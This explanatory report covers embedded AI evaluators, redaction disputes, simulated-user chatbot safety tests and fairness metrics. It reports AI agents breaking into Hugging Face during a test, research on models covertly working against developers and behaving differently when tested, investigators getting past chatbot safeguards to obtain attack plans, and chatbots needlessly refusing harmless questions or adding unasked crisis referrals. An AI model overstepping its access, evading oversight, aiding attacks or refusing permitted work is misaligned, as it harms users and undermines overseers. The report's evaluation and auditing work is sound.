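Companies have mostly given outsiders deeper access through private agreements. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside testers. In return for signing confidentiality agreements, some testers received early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, or the "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. One extract required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, did not limit the grounds for refusal, and treated the answers of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI described its reviews as checks on confidentiality and accuracy, and said that payment never depended on results. But a tester who needs that approval to publish is not independent in the sense used here.

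METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to those models' raw chains of thought. METR could also tell readers whether the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions, and they had not, apart from cases that the report pointed out.

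Pressure for closer scrutiny grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar promise. Outsiders with this access are called embedded evaluators.

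Anthropic began with METR in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. It wanted evaluators to study that information and publish their conclusions, and said they should own no shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team works in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors.

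In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, whose tasks Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for its results. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire is analysing the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz says looks much like contract work.

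The main terms of three of these arrangements compare as follows:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Continuing | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Four months |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
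| Control of the report | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Transluce has editorial control but can't publish results about internal-only models | Apollo publishes two reports but needs confirmation or its own evidence for what staff tell it |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove material in preset categories and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
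| Telling readers about redactions | METR can say whether they affected important findings | Transluce can say whether they affected its conclusions | Apollo can explain how they affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's other terms. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. The ban on publishing about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, since Transluce will have access to at least one and could find a problem that it cannot make public.

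OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Its principles for outside assessors, published in September, included time to fix problems first (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is easy to justify for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder for a finding that the company's own tests are weak.

Several researchers objected that OpenAI's terms fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to staff. If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, they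 must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the assessors' right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement. These explanations help readers tell whether the assessors found nothing or were unable to look, though they do not recover the missing evidence.

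### When the company removes the evidence

METR's first major report from inside Anthropic after the October announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from this report, not only information in the preset categories it described in October.

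METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. White said the company broadly agreed with the report, but that the missing details could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material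 but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne's argument is persuasive because a second body could check METR's interpretation confidentially, without giving the details to competitors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar arrangement, with a redacted report for the public and a full version for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators.

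### How much confidence an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* comes from a large group led by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of auditing. The paper grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit, mainly of a particular system, in which the auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper places the best current practice here and recommends this level as a minimum for advanced AI.
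- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and covers risks across the company. Auditors take less on trust, and the paper recommends it as the next goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 would go further into the company's systems and decisions, with fewer untested assumptions. It is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would involve continuous checking, thorough enough for auditors to rule out any significant deception by the company. This is not yet feasible either.

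By these descriptions, Transluce's six-week pilot looks closer to AAL-1 and METR's work at Anthropic closer to AAL-2. But the levels mainly describe how much the auditors can know. If the company redacts most of the evidence from an audit at one of the higher levels, the public may still have little to examine and would then have to trust the auditor.

At every level, access should match the questions the auditors are trying to answer. It may include training records, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. Where information is too sensitive to share widely, a few auditors could read it on the company's premises. The paper also recommends that findings lapse when the facts behind them change, since an update can make a report misleading within days.

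### Outside testing, inside access and the cost of each

Supporters of inside access argue that some risks never show up in a finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example. The behaviour arose long before release, so a test of the final model could not have caught it. A model may do harm while only the company's own staff are using it, and the danger may depend on how closely the company monitors the model. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that outsiders who rely on a company's published results often can't tell whether it has softened or withheld the bad ones.

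These points make a strong case for inspecting how companies train and supervise their models. However, OpenAI's first embedded assessments concern training and internal use, so they do not replace outside tests of the products the public uses. Some of the paper's authors also work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which stand to gain from wider use of inside audits. This is a reason to look closely at the terms these organisations accept, though it does not make the argument wrong.

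The main objection to inside access is that an auditor who depends on a company's permission may hesitate to offend it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners have legal powers that METR lacks.

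METR published an uncomfortable finding and said how much evidence Anthropic removed, which suggests that it has kept some independence. But one report can't show what METR would do if Anthropic threatened to end the arrangement. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. A law could go further by giving auditors a right of entry that the company cannot withdraw. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

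## Safety tests with simulated users

In a basic safety test of a chatbot, the auditor invents a user, sends requests in that user's name and counts the harmful answers. The resulting percentage covers only the chatbot's answers to one set of requests from one kind of account, as marked by one group of graders, though news reports often quote it as if it described the whole product. Changing the requests, the kind of account or the graders can change the figure substantially.

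### Building the test

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules on online platforms, ran one of the best-known tests of this kind on ChatGPT in mid-2025. Its *Fake Friend*, published that August, describes the method.

The researchers chose three kinds of harm: suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and alcohol and drugs. For each, they wrote a persona, a short description of an invented user. The personas were a depressed girl, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy who wanted to impress his friends. All three were 13 and lived in the United States. The researchers then wrote 20 requests for each persona.

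These early decisions strongly affect the result. Chatbots handle some topics more safely than others, so an auditor who swapped ten requests about suicide for ten about alcohol would probably get a different rate from the same product. The severity of the requests also matters, because a chatbot may refuse blunt requests for dangerous instructions but answer vaguer ones. CCDH's list contained only requests about serious harm, which is a sensible way to find failures but leaves out the homework questions and small talk that a teenager would also send.

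Next, the researchers opened a free account for each persona, gave its age as 13 and left nearly all the settings at their defaults. On each account, a tester held a conversation of up to two hours with GPT-4o. The tester worked through the 20 requests, followed up on some of ChatGPT's suggestions and tried simple ways around any refusals. The earliest harmful answers CCDH lists came within 2 minutes for self-harm and alcohol, and within 20 minutes for eating disorders.

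Long conversations can reveal problems that build up over many messages, as in the delusion tests by Kirgis and colleagues. But it is hard to calculate a rate from them, because each message depends on the last reply and nobody could repeat the conversation exactly. The timings also depend on how fast the tester types and which requests come first.

To get a percentage, CCDH sent each of the 60 requests 20 times through the API. Its researchers marked 638 of the 1,200 answers, or 53%, as harmful. Of those 638 answers, 297 also suggested a way to continue the conversation.

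Repeating each request is useful because a chatbot's answers vary, but the average can hide how the failures were spread. With the 53% failure rate, GPT-4o might have failed every time on about 32 of the requests and never on the other 28, or it might have failed about half the time on all of them. In the second case, a user who asked again would soon get a harmful answer to anything on the list. An auditor should therefore publish the rate for each request as well as the average. Repeats narrow the margin of error for the requests on the list, but not for others the researchers might have written.

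When CCDH moved to the API, its requests no longer came from an account with a registered age, so the model had no indication that the user was a child unless the request included one. CCDH's evidence about how ChatGPT treated a child's account therefore comes from only three conversations.

The rate also depends on what counts as harmful. CCDH's researchers counted an answer as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour, even if it included a warning. Graders who gave credit for a clear warning would have reported a lower rate.

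### Why 53% and 41% do not show improvement

CCDH has since published several more tests, and the headline figures look like a series:

| Published | What CCDH tested | Headline result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-4o by API, with 60 requests sent 20 times each | 53% of answers harmful |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 and GPT-4o, with 120 requests each | 63 of GPT-5's 120 answers harmful (53%), more than for GPT-4o |
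| March 2026 | Ten chatbots, with 18 scenarios about planning violence | About 75% of 720 answers gave practical help |
| November 2026 | ChatGPT, with simulated children | 41% of answers harmful, or 82% when testers used simple ways round the safeguards |

The October 2025 study is the best of these for judging change over time because it compared two models in the same test. Futurism reports that GPT-5 answered some requests that GPT-4o had refused. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 also encouraged the user to keep talking in 99% of cases. The newer model therefore did worse, but with only 120 answers from each, part of the gap could be chance.

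CCDH worked with CNN on the March 2026 study. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys and asked for help with attacks on schools, politicians and synagogues. The tests took place in November and December 2025. In *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*, Cueto counts 720 answers in total, which works out to 72 per chatbot.

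The chatbots varied widely around the 75% average. ASIS International reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of its answers and Meta AI in 97%, whereas Claude discouraged the user in 76%. The average also gives Replika the same weight as ChatGPT, which has far more users. Gizmodo found the study limited in scope and statistical rigour, which is a good reason not to rank chatbots with similar scores. Perplexity and Meta AI, for example, differ by only two answers out of 72. The gap between Perplexity and Claude is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

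In November 2026, CCDH's *Safety Not Found* examined ChatGPT again. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports rates of 41% and 82% but not the number of answers or the model version behind them.

The fall from 53% to 41% could have several causes. The product changed in the 15 months between the two reports, and CCDH may also have changed the requests, the route or the grading. A difference in how often the requests used tricks to get round safeguards could even account for the whole fall. Suppose ChatGPT had not changed, and always gave harmful answers to 41% of plain requests and 82% of those that used a trick. A test with only plain requests would then give a rate of 41%, and a test in which 29% of requests used a trick would give about 53% (0.71 × 41 + 0.29 × 82).

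To show that a tool had improved, an auditor would send the same requests by the same route to the old and new versions. The same graders would then mark all the answers without knowing which version produced them. If the company had withdrawn the old version, the graders could mark its saved answers again alongside the new ones.

The gap between 41% and 82% is more informative than the fall from 53%, because both figures come from one study. It suggests that a simple second attempt got past many of ChatGPT's refusals. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said of the 2025 study, "We weren't trying to trick ChatGPT" (Education Week, 2025). That reasonably describes the main requests, but the testers also worked round refusals, and separate rates show how much this matters.

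### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI responded to the August 2025 study by saying it was improving ChatGPT's ability to detect emotional distress. It did not address the findings directly, according to the Associated Press report carried by MarketBeat. In October, OpenAI objected that the comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o did not reflect safeguards it had added to ChatGPT earlier that month, including parental controls and routing sensitive conversations to other models.

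The October objection is a good reason not to apply the 53% figure for GPT-5 to later versions of ChatGPT, but it does not cast doubt on what the researchers recorded from the version they tested.

A related objection to the August figure is that it came through the API, without the app's safeguards. In an audit, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found that ChatGPT was safer in the app than through the API. However, the app and the API mostly used different models, so the Centre could not tell whether the safeguards made the difference.

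CCDH also obtained harmful answers in the app itself, in the three long conversations and in a later test of GPT-5. For the GPT-5 test, in September 2025, CCDH researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. They reported the 20 most harmful answers through OpenAI's form for EU users and received one reply in two weeks, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

*Fake Friend* includes the requests, so OpenAI could have helped settle the matter by running them through the app on teenagers' accounts and publishing the results.

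### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after launch

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of instructions, filters and features that it turns on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had just finished testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts. It repeated the same requests on the same kinds of account after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s and described five main failures:

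- Parents rarely received alerts when a teenager discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.
- ChatGPT gave no hotline or medical referral in about a quarter of the answers that called for one.
- It still talked like a friend, although OpenAI's own rules for under-18s discourage this. Most answers to a set of 168 personal and social questions were much the same as before the launch.
- Students could easily avoid Study mode, which is supposed to tutor them instead of giving answers. When it was off, ChatGPT suggested it in 91% of runs but still completed all 80 assignments. Before the launch it had completed about 80%.
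- Teenagers who register as adults may never get the protections. Testers sent about 1,000 messages over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and sometimes said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never switched an account to the teen version.

The last of these also occurs outside OpenAI's new product. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) audited popular chatbots using simulated children and found that the chatbots could estimate a user's age well but did not block the users they had identified as children.

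For the second failure, Common Sense Media set its standard before testing. Three psychiatrists went through 390 requests about mental health and decided that 201 of them called for a crisis resource. These are the results for the 201:

| What the answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
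| Any of these, or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six answers, which could easily be chance. Hotline referrals fell by more, about 20 answers, with the steepest drop for depression, from 63% to 3%. But the new teen settings may not be the cause. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. It also did not calculate how often its graders agreed.

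The organisation applies a stricter test to five severe harms, for which it expects a product to recognise a crisis at least 95% of the time. ChatGPT fell short on three: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis or mania. Google's AI search features had failed on all five in July 2026, in a study of more than 2,600 searches (Axios, *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests*, 2026).

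Common Sense Media also found that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in its tests, and its clinical reviewers thought much of the crisis advice was sound. Neither this finding nor CCDH's 41%, published less than two months later, refutes the other, because the two groups wrote their own requests and counted different things. Common Sense Media mainly counted help that ChatGPT failed to offer, such as a hotline number, while CCDH counted dangerous content.

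### Testing the alerts to parents

Common Sense Media tested the alerts in a separate experiment. It opened more than a dozen free accounts, linked each to a parent's account and used four personas, all in a serious crisis. The conversations became explicit within the first few exchanges and lasted from under five minutes to an hour, but none produced an alert.

The main tests, which lasted for weeks, produced four parent alerts. Before the launch, a 13-year-old's account sent 990 requests, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource. The parent received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, a second account sent 450 requests, 251 of them serious, and the parent received two alerts within an hour of testing on those topics. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on a long history of troubling messages,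 not on how serious any one message is.

OpenAI read a draft of the assessment and replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It then added this requirement to its help page. Common Sense Media found that it had linked some test accounts for less than three hours and others for longer, and stood by its conclusion.

OpenAI's point weakens the experiment but doesn't overturn it. The accounts linked for less than three hours can't show whether the system recognises a crisis, but those linked for longer produced no alerts either. The delay is also a finding, because a worried parent who linked the accounts that evening would have had no reason to expect it. Common Sense Media could remove the doubt by repeating the experiment with accounts linked a day earlier.

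Its explanation about account history is less well supported. The accounts that produced alerts were on paid plans and had probably been linked for much longer than the new accounts, which were free. Either difference might also explain the result.

An earlier study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026), looked at a wider range of dangers. The researchers used an AI model to write requests in a child's voice. They sent each request through the API, rewording it up to 15 times and stopping if it drew an inappropriate answer. People then entered selected requests into ChatGPT from a child's account while the researchers watched the linked parent's inbox.

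Requests about physical harm produced the most alerts, and those about pornography and health produced some. Requests about privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware produced none, probably because they were outside the system's scope. According to Common Sense Media, OpenAI had said that the alerts covered suicide, self-harm and violent activity. Parents may well want alerts about fraud too, but that is an objection to what OpenAI chose to cover rather than evidence that the alerts failed.

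The method also shows how the choice of requests can raise a failure rate, because requests that auditors reword until they fail will fail more often than the ones children normally send. Ersoz and colleagues said they were not trying to estimate how common unsafe outcomes are.

### Covert tests of attack planning

For some harms, a single failure is serious enough to report. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) secretly tested whether chatbots would help plan an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released to the public in November, covers the four platforms it identified as the most used: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb and two to one about the electrical grid.

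Every platform's safeguards responded, for example by refusing or by suspending the account. The investigators got past them with common techniques, and each platform produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. GAO then used research, surveillance and expert interviews to check that the plans were feasible. It labelled the platforms A to D in its results, so readers can't tell which one produced which plan. The companies generally said they would keep improving safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO* (2026).

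All four of GAO's attempts succeeded, but it tested each platform only once and said that the sample was not statistically significant, so the result does not mean that the safeguards fail 100% of the time. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the news coverage, notes that outlets varied in how much of this they reported. Some said that the safeguards had "failed", the word used by GAO's Kevin Walsh, while others said that they had worked at first before investigators circumvented them. Both descriptions are accurate, but for an attack that could kill many people, it matters more that a determined user got through than that the first attempt was refused.

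GAO says that the information the chatbots gave was not new, but that they assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months, and that the time could vary with the user's experience. Measuring the time saved would require a comparison group of people with similar skill who try the same task with only a search engine. It would also help to test people without an investigator's training, since a chatbot might make the most difference to them.

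### From a failure rate to real-world frequency

These studies show that failures can happen, and some show that they happen easily. They do not show how often real users meet them. That depends on how common each kind of request is as well as how often the chatbot fails on it:

real-world rate = the sum, over all kinds of request, of (share of real requests × failure rate)

A safety test estimates how often a tool fails on each kind of request on its list. It does not measure how often users make each kind of request, and a simple average of the results treats every request on the list as equally common.

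Suppose that 1 in 1,000 messages from teenagers resembles the requests in a CCDH test, and that 41% of those messages get a harmful answer. If teenagers sent 100 million messages a week, 41,000 of them (0.041%) would get harmful answers. If only 1 message in 100,000 were of this kind, the number would fall to 410, but the audit's result would still be 41%.

A low rate of harmful answers per message can also hide a high risk for some people, because a small number of people send a disproportionate share of dangerous requests. If a teenager in crisis sends ten such messages in one evening, each with an independent 10% chance of a harmful answer, the chance of receiving at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A company that published only the share of all its answers that were harmful could almost completely hide the risk to these users.

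Only the company has the data to estimate these rates properly. An outside auditor would need:

- the number of users and conversations involving each dangerous topic, by age group, with an explanation of how the company estimates age;
- a random sample of real conversations, including ones that the company's filters did not flag;
- how often people try again after a refusal, and how often that works;
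- how many alerts the company sent, how quickly, and how many crises it missed.

It is easy to overlook harmful answers in conversations that a company's filters didn't flag. Suppose the filters flag 1,000 out of a million conversations, and graders find that 300 of these contain a harmful answer. The graders then read a random 5,000 of the other 999,000 and find two more. At that rate, the filters missed about 400 harmful conversations, so the total is closer to 700 than 300, and counting only the flagged ones would leave out more than half. An estimate based on two cases is very rough, so a real study would need a larger sample.

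CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) calls for laws that would make companies publish data on harmful requests and on how well their safeguards perform in real use. Even without that data, a failure rate on requests that testers chose is good evidence against a claim that a safeguard works reliably, and it can show which of several products did better on the same test.

### Needless refusals and false alarms

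Auditors who send only dangerous requests can't distinguish a chatbot that answers safely and well from one that refuses everything. The latter would score 0% on CCDH's test but be useless. Ersoz and colleagues also included harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and found that ChatGPT often blocked them, including questions about anatomy homework, basic online security and history that quoted racist language.

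Needless warnings are a milder version of the same error. Common Sense Media's experts judged that none of its 30 requests about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) called for a crisis resource, but 27 of ChatGPT's answers included one. A teenager who keeps seeing such referrals may stop reading them before one matters. Auditors can address this by also testing harmless requests on the same topics and reporting both error rates together. For example, a fall in harmful answers from 10% to 5% would be much less impressive if needless refusals had risen from 5% to 40%.

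Alerts to parents involve a similar trade-off, which may partly explain why OpenAI sends so few. If 100 out of 100,000 teenagers are in crisis in a given week, a system that detects 90% of crises and has a false positive rate of 1% would send 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so more than nine in ten would be false. Some parents would accept that many false alarms to avoid missing a real crisis, but others would start to ignore them, and a false alert could also expose a private conversation. Every persona in Common Sense Media's alert experiment was in crisis, so the experiment could detect missed alerts but not false ones.

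## Fairness tests that compare groups of people

An alert system that misses 10% of teenagers in crisis might miss 5% of the girls and 15% of the boys, and the overall figure would not show the difference. Auditors therefore calculate results separately for each group. They can use paired tests or run the tool on cases where they already know the person's group and the correct answer. The choice of method affects what they can say about the cause of a gap.

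### Paired tests and labelled test sets

If a hiring tool treats one kind of name worse across many pairs of otherwise identical CVs, and chance can't explain it, the name must be the cause. But a name can suggest class, age or religion as well as race, and the result doesn't show which of these the tool reacted to.

The pairs also have to match in every other respect, which is hard with ordinary writing. Harvey and colleagues examined tweets in African American English that other researchers had used to test language models. Paid workers had rewritten each tweet in standard American English. In more than 10% of pairs, the original contained more swear words than the rewrite. Rude messages tend to draw ruder replies from a language model, so researchers using these pairs could mistake the effect of swearing for that of dialect.

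Auditors who use a labelled test set collect photographs, records or questions, note which group each belongs to, and compare the tool's outputs with the correct answers to find its error rate for each group. This can show that a tool works worse for one group, but not why, because the groups may differ in other ways.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested live police face recognition in London and Cardiff in 2022. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports that the system recognised volunteers aged 20 or under 84% of the time and older ones 90% of the time. However, most of the younger volunteers were police cadets who came on the most crowded day, when taller people could block the camera's view of shorter ones. On that day the system recognised 77% of volunteers under 170 cm and 91% of taller ones.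 Some of the apparent effect of age was therefore probably due to height and crowding.

### Selection rates and the impact ratio

The simplest measure of fairness is the selection rate, the share of a group that gets the job, flat or loan. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 20 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.67.

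US federal guidelines on hiring, adopted in 1978, generally treat an impact ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence of "adverse impact". A ratio of 0.67 would generally meet that standard, but it would not prove discrimination, and an employer could try to show that the selection method was job-related. New York City's hiring-audit law also uses impact ratios.

The ratio and the gap in percentage points can give different impressions. The invented letting chatbot offered viewings to 75% of applicants with white-sounding names and 62% of those with Black-sounding names. Its impact ratio of 0.83 passes the four-fifths guideline, but the 13-point gap failed the researchers' own standard. A tool that selects 2% of one group and 3% of another has the same 0.67 ratio as the hiring example, but a gap of only one point. An auditor should report both selection rates so readers can calculate either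 measure.

### Errors, and why equal treatment has several meanings

Selection rates don't show whether the tool was right about anyone. When auditors know the ground truth, they can also measure three kinds of accuracy:

- **False positive rate:** among people the tool should not flag, the share it flags anyway.
- **False negative rate:** among people the tool should flag, the share it misses.
- **Precision:** among people the tool flags, the share it was right to flag.

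All three usually can't be equal across groups if the thing the tool predicts is more common in one group. Suppose a tool predicts which tenants will miss a rent payment, and 50% of Group A and 20% of Group B will miss one. In both groups, the tool flags 70% of the tenants who will miss a payment, and 70% of the tenants it flags will miss one.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
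| Will miss a payment | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Missed by the tool | 150 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Precision | 350 of 500 = 70% | 140 of 200 = 70% |
| False negative rate | 150 of 500 = 30% | 60 of 200 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 = 30% | 60 of 800 = 7.5% |

Reliable tenants in Group A are wrongly flagged at four times the rate of those in Group B. The landlord can still truthfully say that flagged tenants are equally likely to be unreliable in both groups.

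The numbers follow from a formula, in which *p* is the share of the group that will miss a payment:

false positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − false negative rate)

The last two parts are about 0.43 and 0.70 for both groups. The first part is 1 for Group A and 0.25 for Group B, which produces the fourfold difference.

Changing the tool to equalise the false positive rates would make the groups differ on one of the other measures. Lowering Group A's rate to 7.5% while still catching 350 people would mean wrongly flagging only about 38, which would raise precision for that group to 90%. Raising Group B's rate to 30% instead would mean wrongly flagging 240 people, which would lower precision there to 37%.

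### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known in 2016 through an argument about COMPAS, a score sold by the company Northpointe that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. ProPublica's Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 for *Machine Bias* (2016). The team checked which of these people faced new charges within two years, and treated a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction of reoffending.

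ProPublica's counts for Black and white defendants support both sides of the argument:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Charged again | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged and charged again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged but not charged again | 805 | 349 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

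ProPublica emphasised COMPAS's error rates. Among people who were not charged again, the tool had flagged Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did face new charges, it had failed to flag a much larger share of white defendants than Black defendants.

Northpointe replied that a fair score should mean the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Among those COMPAS flagged, 37% of Black and 41% of white defendants faced no new charge, so a flag was, if anything, slightly more reliable for Black defendants. The company argued that the gap ProPublica found arose because the two groups reoffended at different rates.

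The difference in recorded reoffending explains much of the gap, but not all of it. By the formula above, if precision and false negative rates had been equal, that difference alone would have made the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. It was actually 1.9 times as high, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were charged again.

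Two mathematical papers soon showed that no adjustment to the score could have satisfied both sides. Alexandra Chouldechova derived the formula and applied it to COMPAS. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. If two groups have different true rates, an imperfect tool generally can't have equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. There are exceptions, such as a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, but a predictor of human behaviour is unlikely to be one.

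The theorem does not settle which measure a court should use. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the chance of being wrongly labelled, while a judge reading a score has more use for precision. The theorem also does not show that true reoffending rates differed as much as recorded rates did. ProPublica counted new charges rather than new crimes, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the ground truth is biased.

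ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. Matias Barenstein found in 2019 that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The error affected precision but made little difference to the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica had based its case.

Choosing a measure is harder still for a general chatbot, which may help with a CV one minute and a medical question the next. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, decline to set one target, such as the 80% ratio, for every use. They want companies to disclose who uses their systems and for what, and organisations that build a model into a product to test it in that setting.

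### CVs with the names swapped

Paired CV tests avoid the argument over true rates because the two applicants have the same qualifications, but they have produced conflicting results when researchers gave the CVs to language models.

An influential early study by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) had results similar to those of older tests of human employers. Wilson and Caliskan used three models to match CVs with job descriptions, and found that the models favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of cases and women's names in only 11.1%. Each case was a statistical comparison between groups of CVs, so the 85.1% does not mean that a white applicant would be preferred 85% of the time.

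Several studies from 2025 found the opposite for women. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored Black men lower. At a given cut-off score, these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. A test that compared only Black and white applicants could have missed part of this, because the higher scores for Black women would have partly offset the lower scores for Black men.

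In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, David Rozado (2025) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs for the same job, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each model received every pair twice, with the names swapped the second time so that neither gender benefited from having the better CV. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. The men's impact ratio is therefore 43.1 ÷ 56.9, or 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold.

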